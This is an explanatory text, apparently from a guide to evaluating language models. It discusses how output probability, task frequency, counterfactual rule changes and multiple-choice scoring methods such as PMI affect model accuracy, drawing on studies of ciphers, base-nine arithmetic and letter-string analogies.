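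This is stronger evidence than a gap in accuracy, because output probability predicts which wrong answer the model will give. A general difficulty with rot-13 would also produce errors in these sentences, but it wouldn't explain why the errors so often restored the original wording.

Some errors come from the prompt rather than from how common a word is. When GPT-4 decoded a shift-by-two cipher of a sentence about a decision influenced by the political climate, it wrote "This decryption was engineered by the programming language of the time." "Decryption" is much rarer than "decision", but it is related to the instructions, which were about ciphers.

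#### Reversing the direction of the task

In encoding, the English sentence is the input and the answer is always a string of coded letters. GPT-4 encoded 21% of the high-probability sentences correctly, 10% of the medium and 11% of the low. With 100 sentences per set, the ten-point difference between high and low is only about twice its standard error, so it is much less certain than the decoding result. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have partly memorised the coded forms of particular words.

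Input probability had no significant effect on GPT-4 in the reversal, Pig Latin or first-letters tasks. In counting, its effects were inconsistent, and small for GPT-4, which counted emojis slightly better than letters even though letters are far more common. Such weak effects are roughly what we would expect from the training objective.

The large effect was in recalling birthdays. GPT-4 gave the right date for 99% of the most frequently mentioned people and 23% of the least mentioned. McCoy and colleagues chose the groups so that each had the same birth dates, which kept the probability of the answers constant.

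They also compare decoding with encoding. Rot-13 moves each letter thirteen places, so applying it twice restores the original text, and both directions use the same mapping. With likely sentences, GPT-4 scored 51% when decoding and 21% when encoding. They conclude that output probability matters more than input probability, because accuracy was higher when the likely text was the output rather than the input.

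A serious objection to this comparison is that the coded answers are longer, averaging 46.4 tokens compared with 19.7 for the English answers. If GPT-4 had been equally accurate on every token in both directions, a score of 51% on the shorter answers would correspond to about 20% on the longer ones, which is almost exactly what it scored. Equal accuracy per token is only an assumption, since a coded token usually covers fewer letters, but length alone could plausibly produce a difference of this size.

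Reversal avoids the problem, because the input and output both average about 20 tokens. GPT-4 scored 97% when it restored likely sentences to their normal order and 86% when it reversed them. GPT-3.5 scored 74% and 46%, respectively.

Article swapping needed a different approach, because its input and output share so many words that their probabilities rise and fall together. McCoy and colleagues ran the task in four versions, which form two pairs. Each pair uses the same two texts, one grammatical and one not, and exchanges the input with the output:

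| Ungrammatical form of "even for a moment" | GPT-4 writes the grammatical text | GPT-4 writes the ungrammatical text |
|---|---|---|
| "even for moment a" | 83% | 57% |
| "even a for moment" | 62% | 5% |

In both pairs, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 did better when the answer was grammatical. The texts also have the same length in both directions. The instruction changes from swapping with the previous word to swapping with the next, but neither instruction was consistently easier.

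However, a model can also get the grammatical answers right by correcting the sentence's grammar, without swapping anything. This doesn't help when the right answer is scrambled, but GPT-4 seemed to try it there. For one low-probability item, it wrote "Hal takes the more props and distributed them across the park in", when the right answer kept the words in a jumbled order. The gap may therefore come partly from grammar correction raising the score on likely sentences, and partly from it lowering the score on unlikely ones. Accuracy on the two sets is not enough to determine how much each effect contributes.

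### Spelling, tokens and grammar

Models process tokens rather than letters, so they might fail a letter cipher because they don't know how their tokens are spelled. McCoy and colleagues tested this by asking GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to spell 1,000 common words that are each a single token. GPT-4 got 99.9% right, and its only error was an "e" in place of the "a" in "backend". GPT-3.5 got 99.8% right, counting as correct 17 answers that separated the letters with hyphens instead of spaces.

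This makes a general inability to spell an unlikely explanation. But it doesn't show that the models can identify the letters in the tokens of a coded message, which are mostly nonsense fragments, or that they can keep track of nearly a hundred letters in sequence. Having the models spell out the coded messages would be a closer check.

Length needs to be matched because length alone can have a large effect. Li, Pei and colleagues (2025) divided the texts in *CipherBank*, a benchmark of nine ciphers, into a short group averaging 70 characters and a long group averaging 182. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, decoded 9.5% of the short texts and 4.5% of the long ones. McCoy and colleagues matched their sentences for length in tokens, using the tokenizer that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 share, and note that a model with a different tokenizer would need new sentences. Anyone reusing theirs should recount the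 tokens for the model under test.

The most important remaining problem is that the low-probability sentences are ungrammatical as well as unlikely, so the 51% and 13% for rot-13 reflect both properties. The medium set and the one-word changes are evidence that probability matters even when the sentences are still grammatical.

The first-letters task uses no sentences. Its answers are single words, such as the common "STOPPED" and the rare "GAMELIN". All the answers and input words have seven letters and two tokens, and the input words are always common. With 1,000 items per set, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 76% for the most common answers to 67% for the rarest, and GPT-3.5's fell from 39% to 18%. So the effect doesn't depend on grammar, but for GPT-4 it was much smaller here than in the sentence tasks. The tasks are too different for this difference in effect size to measure what grammar adds.

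Shuffled sentences may be harder for people too. Someone decoding by hand will often guess the end of a word from its beginning and the words around it, and this works less well when the words are shuffled. McCoy and colleagues did not test people. They expect people to depend less on probability than language models do, but acknowledge that people process likely sentences more easily. They also think people would probably make the same corrections in the one-word experiment, such as reading "owl" as "own". The study shows what was hard for these models, but without results from people on the same items, it can't show that only models have this difficulty.

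An examiner can look for each of these problems in the results and add a condition to test it:

| Possible cause of the gap | Sign to look for | Condition to add | What it would rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answers or messages | Accuracy falls with token count within a set | Items with equal token counts for the tested model | If the gap remains, length is not the cause |
| Poor knowledge of spelling | Errors fall on tokens that the model also misspells | Spelling out the coded messages | Perfect spelling rules out missing letter knowledge |
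| Familiar coded words | Common words come out right even in shuffled sentences | The same words in likely and unlikely orders | If the gap remains, word familiarity is not enough to explain it |
| Broken grammar | Only the shuffled set has low scores | Grammatical sentences as improbable as the shuffled ones | If they score equally low, grammar is not needed for the effect |
| Difficulty writing odd text at all | Wrong answers are tidied-up versions of the right ones | Copying the same sentences without a cipher | Perfect copying rules out a problem with writing them |
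| Items that are harder for anyone | People make more errors on the same items | A group of people with paper and enough time | If people show no gap, the items are not harder for everyone |

The grammatical sentences in the fourth row would take some effort to write. The medium set has an average log probability of −86.3, which is closer to the average for ordinary sentences than to the −144.5 for shuffled ones. Telling the model that the answer may not make sense would also be a useful test. If the gap then shrinks, part of it came from the model treating a correct but strange answer as a mistake to fix.

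### Tests on newer models that answer directly

Few published studies appear to have repeated this design on later models that are not reasoning models. The closest is *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (Musawi and Lu, 2025), which tested GPT-4o and several open models on 25 texts of English words and 25 of nonsense words such as "rakibo". With a shift of three and a request for only the answer, GPT-4o got 64% of the English items and 10% of the nonsense items right. These scores combine encoding and decoding. The two Llama 3.1 models and the smaller Qwen2.5 scored 0% on both kinds of text, and the larger Qwen2.5 scored 4% on English and 0% on nonsense, so these models' results are almost no help in measuring the effect of output probability.

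Musawi and Lu think GPT-4o did better on English words than on nonsense words because it had memorised the coded forms of English words. A bias towards likely answers would also favour English, and so might tokenization, since nonsense words usually break into more tokens. GPT-4o got the first letter of the answer right for 87% of English items and 84% of nonsense items, but the third letter right for only 65% and 52%. Memorisation should help from the first letter, whereas a likely word becomes easier to guess once part of it is written. The growing gap therefore fits an effect of output probability somewhat better than memorisation, though these averages combine four shifts, three prompts and both directions.

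English was not always an advantage. With a shift of nine and the same answer-only prompt, GPT-4o's character error rate was 56% on English and 50% on nonsense, and it got hardly any whole answers right in either case. One possible reason for the higher error rate on English is that GPT-4o sometimes wrote fluent but unrelated English when it could not decode the message, as GPT-4 did when it produced the line from Hamlet.

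Musawi and Lu also noticed that when the prompt left the format open, GPT-4o wrote out its letter substitutions for decoding but not for encoding. They suggest that its training consisted mainly of decoding examples. If the same was true of GPT-4, the comparison between its decoding and encoding scores would have a second problem besides answer length, because decoding would be the more common task in training.

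Li and colleagues provide some evidence from another model. They added noise to the 40 texts in their benchmark that were most predictable to a language model, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 59% to 25%. Models also often replaced words with synonyms instead of decoding every letter. But noise can change the length and tokens of a message as well as its probability, and the models had to work out the cipher from three examples, which is harder than applying a stated rule.

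Later discussions of the original result should not count as further tests of it. For instance, *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) uses the result to illustrate how the problem a system learned to solve can explain its behaviour.

None of this gives a reliable estimate of the effect in a newer model that answers directly. McCoy and colleagues have released their sentences and code, so an examiner could rerun the original test, but the sentences have been public since 2023 and may now be in training data. Repeating the four steps with recent articles and the tokenizer of the model under test would be safer.

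## Changing how common the task is while the procedure stays the same

To test for an effect of task frequency, an examiner needs two tasks that take the same work but differ in how often people write about them. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit is a common task. It means multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32, and text for international readers often gives both temperatures side by side. Multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31 has no everyday use, so a model will have had few examples of it in training. Starting from 328, the two calculations are:

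Common function: 328 × 9 = 2,952, then 2,952 ÷ 5 = 590.4, then 590.4 + 32 = 622.4

Rare function: 328 × 7 = 2,296, then 2,296 ÷ 5 = 459.2, then 459.2 + 31 = 490.2

Anyone who can do the first sum can do the second. When McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-4 both, it answered 622.4 to the first and 457.6 to the second. With whole-number inputs between 0 and 999, it was right 33% of the time on the common function and never on the rare one.

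### Common and rare versions of small tasks

McCoy and colleagues built several such pairs. GPT-4's accuracy on them in 2023 was:

| Common task | Rare task | Common | Rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode rot-13 | Decode a shift of two, about 60 times rarer in web text | 51% | 2% |
| Convert Celsius to Fahrenheit | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 33% | 0% |
| Join the first letters of seven words | Join the second letters | 76% | 3% |
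| Put a sentence into the commonest form of Pig Latin | Put it into a rare form | 42% | 23% |
| Sort words alphabetically | Sort them in reverse | 80% | 32% |

The ciphers provide the best evidence that the rare task is no harder in itself. GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences with a shift of one and 76% with a shift of three, but only 2% with a shift of two. If larger shifts were harder because they take more counting, accuracy for a shift of two would fall between the other two figures. Rot-13, a shift of 13, is the same in both directions, so a model that confuses them still gets the right answer. Shifts of one and three lack this advantage, yet GPT-4 did even better on them. Its accuracy was below 3% on each of the 22 shifts other than one, three and 13.

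However, GPT-4's accuracy on the three successful shifts doesn't follow their frequency. Rot-13 is by far the most common in C4, but GPT-4 did worse on it than on the other two. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training text may have contained fewer forum posts than C4, where rot-13 mostly appears in such posts, and more explanations of ciphers, which mostly use shifts of one and three.

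The journal version by McCoy and colleagues compares rot-13 with a rarer cipher, a shift of twelve. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 were significantly better at decoding rot-13, and the other two models scored near zero on every shift. Claude 3 also did well on some rare shifts, which suggests it had a more general procedure, but its accuracy was still highest on rot-13.

#### Keeping the answers equally likely

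A rare task can also have less likely answers, and then comparing it with the common task measures both effects together. In the temperature example, the two functions give different answers for the same input, and one set of answers might be more common in text. McCoy and colleagues therefore ran a second version with the same answers and different inputs. For instance, 323 under the common function and 416 under the rare one both give 613.4. In this version, GPT-4 scored 44% on the common function and 0% on the rare one, and GPT-3.5 scored 60% and 1%, so the gap is not explained by one function having likelier answers.

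They also used the same answers for both letter-joining tasks. The first letters of "revolve edifice scrappy panicky outlast negated drizzle" spell RESPOND, and so do the second letters of "prequel leaping ascetic splurge policed invader edifice". The input words for both tasks came from the same vocabulary.

Pig Latin is harder to control. Speakers move a word's opening consonants to the end and add "-ay", so "frog" becomes "ogfray". They disagree about words that begin with a vowel, so "and" can become "andway", "anday", "andyay" or "andhay". McCoy and colleagues found 68, 46, 26 and 8 mentions of these four forms, respectively, in the Pile, another public corpus. GPT-4's accuracy at writing them rose with their frequency, from 23% for the rarest to 42% for the most common, although the forms differ by at most one letter, and only in words that begin with a vowel.

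But writing a rare form of Pig Latin also means writing less likely text. Turning Pig Latin back into English avoids this problem, because the answer is the same English sentence whichever form the model starts from. In that direction, the choice among these forms had no significant effect on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Part of the gap between 42% and 23% could therefore be an effect of output probability, though McCoy and colleagues also suggest that an unfamiliar ending may be easier to remove than to produce.

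Boar Etruscan is an invented variant of Pig Latin that adds "-uv" instead of "-ay" to every word. GPT-4 wrote 39% of sentences correctly in Pig Latin and 13% in Boar Etruscan. It was also significantly worse at turning Boar Etruscan back into English, so how common the task is has some effect even when the correct answers are the same.

### Changing a rule that people usually take for granted

Most tasks come with assumptions that nobody states, such as that numbers are in base ten. A *counterfactual task variant* needs the same kind of procedure under an unusual rule or unusual facts. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, tested four models on eleven tasks and counterfactual variants of each. They describe a task as a function f that turns an input x into an answer under a set of conditions w:

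answer = f(x, w)

An ordinary test changes x and keeps w fixed, but Wu and colleagues changed w, for example by switching addition from base ten to base nine. In base ten, 27 + 35 is 62. In base nine, 7 + 5 is one nine and three units, so the units digit is 3 and the carried 1 makes the other digit 6, giving 63. The method of adding columns and carrying is the same, except that the carry happens at nine instead of ten.

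Three of their tasks show the pattern. These are the results for GPT-4 when the prompt encouraged it to think step by step:

| Task | Usual rule | Changed rule | Accuracy, usual | Accuracy, changed | Comprehension check, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add two-digit numbers | Base ten | Base nine | 98% | 39% | 90% |
| Work out what a program prints | Positions in a list count from 0 | Positions count from 1 | 74% | 25% | 91% |
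| Judge whether a chess opening is legal | Normal starting position | Knights and bishops swapped | 88% | 54% | 100% |

Half of the chess openings were legal, so guessing would have scored 50%, and GPT-4 did hardly better than that with the pieces swapped.

These results are from early 2023, so they are a poor guide to how well a current model would add in base nine. The design is still useful, particularly the last column of the table. A model might fail a changed task because it missed the change and kept using the ordinary rule. Wu and colleagues therefore gave each model a *comprehension check*, a much simpler question whose answer also depends on the changed rule. For arithmetic, they asked which number comes after a given one. In base nine, the number after 28 is 30. For programming, they asked for a single item from a list. Position 4 in "qrstu" is "u" in ordinary Python, which counts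 from 0, but "t" in their invented version, which counts from 1. For chess, they asked where the knights and bishops start.

GPT-4 usually passed the checks, so misunderstanding the instructions cannot account for most of its errors. But an early version of Claude, which scored 99% in base ten and 1% in base nine, passed only 48% of the base-nine checks. Wu and colleagues still regard such a large drop as strong evidence that the model had learned a method specific to base ten. It could equally have been adding in base ten throughout because it had not understood the instruction, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

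#### Is the changed rule rare, or just different?

When GPT-4 was asked for an answer without step-by-step working, its score depended more on how common the base was than on how close it was to ten. Bases nine and eleven are the closest to ten, but bases eight and sixteen are more common because programmers use them. GPT-4 scored 82% in base eight and 63% in base sixteen, compared with 23% in base nine and 38% in base eleven.

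A change that looks strange to the examiner may be fairly common in training text. Wu and colleagues asked models for the coordinates of objects in a room, then swapped north and south. PaLM-2, a Google model, scored 84% with the usual directions and 95% with the swapped ones. A possible reason is that some graphics software numbers the vertical axis from the top down. Wu and colleagues did not count how often their conditions occur in a corpus, but the PaLM-2 result shows why an examiner should try to, using the methods described in a later section.

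With sixteen worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4's accuracy at base-nine addition rose from 39% to 88%, against 99.9% in both base eight and base ten. Wu and colleagues stress that a gap between base nine and base ten persisted, but the examples removed about four-fifths of it. A model that can add in base nine after sixteen examples must already have had most of what it needed, even if it did not use it reliably when given only an instruction.

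They also found that base-ten accuracy fell more slowly than accuracy in other bases as the numbers got longer, and they take this as a sign of memorised sums. The base-nine result has a simpler explanation. If a model adds each column correctly with the same probability, doubling the number of columns squares its accuracy. GPT-4 scored 38.6% on two-digit sums in base nine, which squares to 14.9%, and it scored 14.6% on four-digit sums. In bases eleven and sixteen, accuracy fell much more steeply than squaring would predict, so something else must have gone wrong there.

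On most tasks, models that did better under the usual rule also did better under the changed one. Wu and colleagues conclude that ordinary benchmark scores are still informative about general ability, and that both reasoning and recitation can contribute to the same score.

### Fresh texts under an old cipher

Musawi and Lu intended their cipher test, which compares English with nonsense words, as a *contamination-resistant* benchmark. By this they mean one that can supply endless new items of constant difficulty at almost no cost, so that having trained on old items gives a model no advantage. These are GPT-4o's scores for three of the shifts, with encoding and decoding combined:

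| Text | Prompt | Shift of 3 | Shift of 6 | Shift of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Answer only | 64% | 11% | 4% |
| English | Any format | 82% | 40% | 34% |
| Nonsense | Answer only | 10% | 0% | 2% |
| Nonsense | Any format | 16% | 20% | 18% |

On English text, GPT-4o did far better with a shift of three, the traditional Caesar cipher, than with other shifts. Musawi and Lu attribute this to contamination, but it looks like an effect of task frequency, which testing on new sentences does not remove. Examiners using the benchmark should report each shift separately, because an average would depend on how many common shifts the test included.

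The advantage of the common shift disappeared with nonsense words and a free choice of format. This supports Musawi and Lu's suggestion that GPT-4o had memorised coded English words rather than learned a better way of moving letters. The evidence is weak, since the difference between 16% and 20% is two texts out of fifty. Repeating the test with more texts would show whether practice with a common task had improved the procedure or just let the model memorise some of the answers.

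One of Musawi and Lu's conditions also amounts to a very demanding comprehension check, because the model had to write out a table showing which letter replaces which before answering. GPT-4o produced a usable table 99% of the time for English texts, and those tables were correct. Yet it got only 10% of the English answers right with a shift of six, and 2% with a shift of nine. A model that can give the next number in base nine has understood the rule, but it may not know enough to do the whole task. GPT-4o had written down every substitution it needed and still made mistakes in applying them.

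### Changing the facts in a database

A familiar question can also involve unfamiliar facts. In ordinary use, for example, a company may ask a model about its own records, which may be newer than the training text or deliberately hypothetical. Wang and Liu (2026), in *The Table Says Otherwise*, tested this with a football database of players, clubs, countries and transfers. In a second version, they replaced real facts with false but possible ones, such as a different capital for a country or stadium for a club. They kept the tables and the links between them the same, and instructed the model to use only the tables.

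They wrote 214 questions and asked each one about both databases. The questions have three levels of difficulty:

1. Reading a value from one row of one table, sometimes with a small calculation such as finding a player's age (61 questions).
2. Following a link between tables, for example from a player to a country and then to that country's capital (79 questions).
3. Working out which rows matter before reading or comparing them, for example by finding a player's last transfer before a certain date (74 questions).

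GPT-5.4-Mini, a small OpenAI model, scored the same on both databases at the first level. On the altered database, it scored 10 points (eight questions) lower at the second level and 19 points (fourteen questions) lower at the third. The open model Qwen3.5-9B had a gap of less than 2 points at the first level and 20 points at the second. Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite did best on the hardest questions, scoring 95% on the real facts and 89% on the altered ones, a difference of four questions.

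The first level checks comprehension. GPT-5.4-Mini could read a false capital from a table and report it, so it had no general difficulty accepting altered facts. It began to have trouble when it had to use such a fact as an intermediate step toward another answer.

Memorized facts could explain the gap in two ways. They can let a model answer without following the links between tables, which raises its score on the real database, or they can override the data in the altered database, which lowers its score there. If the first effect explains the gap, the score on the altered database is the better measure of whether the model can follow the links. If the second does, that score underestimates how well the model would do on private records about people absent from its training data. Wang and Liu read the models' explanations and found that many wrong answers cited real-world facts instead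 of the table, which supports the second explanation. Testing the models on a third database with invented players and clubs would show how much each effect contributes, because memorized facts would neither help nor hinder them.

Some details of the design call for caution. Each version fills the blanks in its questions from its own database, so two paired questions may differ in more than the altered fact. GPT-4o graded the answers, although Wang and Liu checked samples of its judgments by hand. Some weak models had small gaps only because they also did badly on the real facts, so Wang and Liu rightly give most weight to models that did reasonably well on the original database.

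### Whether people find the rare versions harder too

All these comparisons are open to the objection that an unusual task may be harder for anyone. A person adding 27 + 35 in base nine has to resist writing the base-ten answer, 62, and suppressing a habit takes effort even if the number of steps is the same. In logic, too, people reason more reliably when the subject matter supports the correct inference, as Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) point out in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*. A model that reasons worse from false premises may therefore share a human weakness.

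McCoy and colleagues accept that people often do better on a task they have practised than on a similar new one. They expect the difference to be smaller than in language models, because a person can hold a rule in mind and work through it deliberately. Wu and colleagues also expect people to cope with changed rules if they have enough time, but neither group tested any people.

Researchers tested both people and language models in a dispute over *letter-string analogies*, puzzles in which one string changes into another and the solver makes the same change to a third. If a b c d becomes a b c e, then i j k l becomes i j k m, because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) gave GPT-3 these puzzles and other kinds of analogy. It matched or surpassed people in most settings, and they concluded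 that it had acquired a general ability to solve analogies without training on them.

Many websites discuss puzzles of this kind, so GPT-3 might have relied on familiar examples or on the familiar alphabet. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, gave GPT-3 a scrambled alphabet in the prompt, beginning x y l k w b f z t n j r q a, and moved letters two places instead of one. If x y l k becomes x y l b, for example, then t n j r should become t n j a. GPT-3's accuracy fell below 10% on four of the six types of puzzle. It did much better at removing a repeated letter and at sorting, where all the letters of the answer are already in the question.

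Hodel and West gave the new puzzles to 121 students, who did about as well on them as on the originals, although Webb had expected the new ones to be much harder for people too. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell similarly reported that the accuracy of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 dropped sharply on altered alphabets while people's stayed high.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) argued in their reply, *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, that these puzzles also test counting. To move two places along an unfamiliar alphabet, a solver must find each letter's position, and language models were known to be bad at that. The researchers gave the puzzles to a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. It used code to look up the letters' positions without being told to, and performed about as well as people. Without code, GPT-4 did significantly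 worse than people.

#### How difficult the puzzles were for people

Webb and colleagues also tested people and got a different result from Hodel and West. Their participants, recruited online, did significantly worse when letters moved two places instead of one. *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (Long, Xu and Parhi, 2026) gives the average for the two-place puzzles as 51.5%.

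Hodel and West showed their students an extra example that introduced the scrambled alphabet, whereas the only example in the online study used neither that alphabet nor any of the tested changes. The groups probably also differed in other ways, such as motivation and practice with tests. But because their results disagree, there is no single human score to compare a model with. Only the students' results would lead an examiner to conclude that the new puzzles are as easy for people as the old ones.

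#### Whether counting explains the models' errors

The counting explanation works best for two-place steps, since a one-place step only requires finding the letter printed to the right. Lewis and Mitchell's *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) includes a check in which the model has to name the letter after or before a given one in the altered alphabet, and accuracy was generally high. So the models could usually find a neighbouring letter when that was the whole question, though they might still have lost track when a puzzle required it several times.

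The comparison between GPT-4 with and without code also doesn't isolate the effect of running code. Webb and colleagues told the version without code to give only the answer. The version with code wrote out its reasoning, and when it declined to answer, they reran it until it answered. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the written reasoning, since they did not test a GPT-4 that could write out its reasoning but not run code. The finding that GPT-4 with code did about as well as people is also imprecise, because it is based on 60 puzzles for each step size.

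Even so, the reply makes it hard to conclude from the original failures that GPT-4 could not find the analogy. In 46% of its errors, GPT-4 had applied a different rule that also fitted the example, compared with 39% of people's errors in Lewis and Mitchell's study. Running code is a reasonable aid if the claim is about recognising an analogy, but not if the claim is that the model can do everything the puzzle requires unaided.

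#### Results from 2026

Long and colleagues gave the scrambled-alphabet puzzles to five newer models:

| Model | One-place steps | Two-place steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

They did not test the same models on the normal alphabet, so for most of the five we can't say how much the scrambling lowered accuracy. GPT-5.4 is an exception because it scored so close to 100% that its accuracy on the normal alphabet could be at most 0.8 points higher with one-place steps and 2.7 points higher with two-place steps. GLM-5.3 scored well below the online participants on two-place steps, but it might have done badly with the normal alphabet too.

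All the puzzles used a single scrambled alphabet from a set that has been public for years, and newer models may have trained on it. If so, the alphabet is more familiar to them than it was to GPT-3. Shuffling the letters again would take seconds, and testing GPT-5.4 on the new alphabet would show whether its result holds for an unpublished one.

### Building a fair pair

The examiner first needs to check that the two procedures have the same steps, which is easiest to do by writing them out. Wu and colleagues found it difficult to match the steps in some of their tasks. Sums in base nine have slightly more digits on average than sums in base ten, and base eleven needs an extra digit symbol. In a musical task, the model had to name a particular note of a well-known tune in an unusual key. A musician might do this directly, or might recall the note in the usual key and then convert it, which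 adds a step. When an exact match is impossible, the examiner can choose a rare task that lies between two common ones, as a shift of two lies between shifts of one and three.

A second pair of tasks can test whether the change itself causes difficulty. McCoy and colleagues did this with sorting. As their corpus counts predicted, reversing the order greatly affected GPT-4's accuracy on words but hardly affected it on numbers, where it scored 82% in ascending order and 80% in descending order. So sorting backwards is not hard in general. This does not fully answer the objection about habit, since most people also find the alphabet harder to go through backwards than forwards but can count down fairly easily.

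A model that fails with a scrambled alphabet may lack the skill, or the usual alphabetical order may be interfering. Telling these apart requires a version that is unfamiliar but doesn't contradict anything the model has learned. Lewis and Mitchell included alphabets made of symbols, which have no usual order. If a model fails with scrambled letters but succeeds with symbols, the familiar order is probably interfering, but that explanation is unlikely if it fails equally with both.

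The changed rule also has to affect the correct answer to every item, because items that a model can get right while ignoring the rule make the drop in accuracy look smaller than it is. When Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write programs under the rule that positions count from 1, its success rate fell from 87% to 68%, but many of the programs would have worked under either rule. On the 53 problems where an ordinary Python solution would fail under the new rule, the rate fell from 83% to 41%.

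Some changes are so superficial that a model can undo them. In their logic task, Wu and colleagues replaced words to make the premises false, such as by changing "dogs" to "headphones". A model could change "headphones" back to "dogs" and solve the familiar problem. Wu and colleagues suspect that this partly explains why scores on the altered problems were fairly high. A base-nine sum is harder to turn into a familiar problem, although a model could convert the numbers to base ten, add them and convert the result back. This method is valid but takes more steps than the base-ten task, and the examiner should read the working to see which method the model used.

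Both versions of the task need the same prompt format, number of worked examples and access to tools. People in the comparison should get equivalent help, including an example of the changed rule if the model gets one.

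## Correcting multiple-choice scores for likely wording, letters and familiar names

The comparisons described so far need new test items, but examiners more often have to interpret a score on an existing benchmark, and many of these are multiple-choice. Examiners commonly get a model's answer to a multiple-choice question in one of two ways. To score *by text*, they take the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. To score *by letter*, they list the options with labels in the prompt and take the most probable label.

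Scoring each option by the probability a model gives its text favours options with likely wording. Scoring by the probability of the option's letter avoids most of that problem, but models often prefer particular letters. Under either method, a model may also favour famous names. Researchers have proposed corrections for all of these biases, but some also remove part of what the test was meant to measure.

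### Dividing out the probability of the wording

In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) use the question "A human wants to submerge himself in water, what should he use?", with options that include "whirlpool bath" and "puddle". A model may put most of its probability on "bathtub", which is a correct answer but not one of the options. That leaves little for "whirlpool bath", the correct option, which may then score lower than "puddle". Holtzman and colleagues call this *surface form competition* because strings with the same meaning compete for a fixed total of probability.

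They compared several ways of scoring an option y, given a question x. The main three are:

raw score = log P(y | x)

length-normalised score = log P(y | x) / number of tokens in y

domain-conditional PMI score = log P(y | x) − log P(y | d)

PMI stands for *pointwise mutual information*, which measures how much more likely one thing becomes once another is known. Here d is a short text that leads up to an answer without including the question, usually the last words of the prompt. The second term therefore estimates the option's output probability, and subtracting its logarithm is equivalent to dividing by that probability.

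One of their examples begins "The bar closed because" and offers the endings "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM". GPT-3 assigned a higher probability to the first, although bars usually close at a fixed hour. Here d is the single word "because". In the table, −16 is roughly the log probability GPT-3 assigned, and the other log probabilities are invented.

| | "it was crowded." | "it was 3 AM." |
|---|---|---|
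| Tokens | 4 | 5 |
| Raw score | −14 | −16 |
| Length-normalised score | −3.5 | −3.2 |
| Log probability after "because" alone | −17 | −22 |
| PMI score | 3 | 6 |

"Crowded" has the highest raw score, but "3 AM" has the highest PMI score, because knowing that the bar closed makes "3 AM" about 400 times as likely and "crowded" only about 20 times as likely. Length normalisation also gives the right answer here, but only because "3 AM" has an extra token. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that length normalisation often works as a rough substitute for PMI, since longer strings tend to be less likely.

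In terms of Bayes' rule, PMI scoring divides out the prior and ranks the options by likelihood alone. This is an improvement when the prior reflects only wording, but it also discards any information the prior carries about the right answer.

Both cases occur in their results for the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters. The model is long out of date, but the pattern is still instructive. OpenBookQA and the two ARC sets contain school science questions, CommonsenseQA covers everyday knowledge, and HellaSwag involves choosing the best ending to a passage.

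| Benchmark | Chance | Most probable option after d, without the question | Raw | Length-normalised | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 25% | 10.6% | 33.2% | 43.8% | 58.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | 20% | 16.3% | 61.0% | 57.4% | 66.7% |
| ARC-Challenge | 25% | 22.6% | 40.2% | 43.2% | 45.5% |
| ARC-Easy | 25% | 36.2% | 73.5% | 67.0% | 63.3% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 43.5% | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |

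The third column helps explain why PMI raised the OpenBookQA score by 25 points and lowered the ARC-Easy score by 10. On OpenBookQA, picking the most likely string without reading the question gives 10.6%, far below chance. The right answers there are usually unlikely strings, so raw scoring puts them at a disadvantage. On ARC-Easy, the same strategy gives 36.2%, so likely wording is a clue to the right answer, and PMI removes that clue. Holtzman and colleagues give much the same explanation for ARC-Easy, where they found many stock answers, such as "ocean water evaporates and then condenses in the air".

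It is hard to say whether 73.5% or 63.3% better measures what GPT-3 knew about science. The higher figure probably includes marks for rejecting odd-sounding options. But a sentence about evaporation may be a stock phrase because it is true and teachers repeat it, so its high probability may partly reflect knowledge. Reporting both scores along with the score the model gets when the question is left out at least shows readers whether the wording favors right or wrong answers.

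Holtzman and colleagues also tested whether surface form competition was the cause. They took COPA, a set of cause-and-effect questions, and reversed the items so that the options came first, as in "It was 3 AM so the bar closed". The model then scores the same final words for every option, which leaves no competing strings. Some of the smaller models did better on the reversed items than with raw scoring on the originals. The largest GPT-3 did slightly worse, with a raw score of 83.6% on the reversed items and 85.2% on the originals, while PMI scoring gave 89.2% on the originals. The less natural phrasing of the reversed items may have lowered the score, but for this model the experiment only weakly supports the explanation.

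### How much probability falls outside the options

An examiner can check whether competition could have changed a particular answer. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, add up the probabilities of the listed options. Whatever remains lies on other strings, some of which may be synonyms of an option. Competition cannot have changed the answer if

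1 − (sum of the options' probabilities) < (highest option's probability) − (second-highest option's probability)

If "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, only 0.10 remains. Even if all of it belonged to synonyms of "puddle", that option would reach just 0.45. If the probabilities were 0.30 and 0.20 instead, 0.50 would remain, and synonyms could easily reverse the order. The check is useful because it doesn't require a list of synonyms.

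Wiegreffe and colleagues found that showing the options in the prompt, along with a worked example, is an easy way to reduce the probability that falls outside the listed answers. When the options were lettered, nearly all the probability fell on the listed answers. For instruction-tuned models given two examples, competition from other wordings could have affected at most 5% of items.

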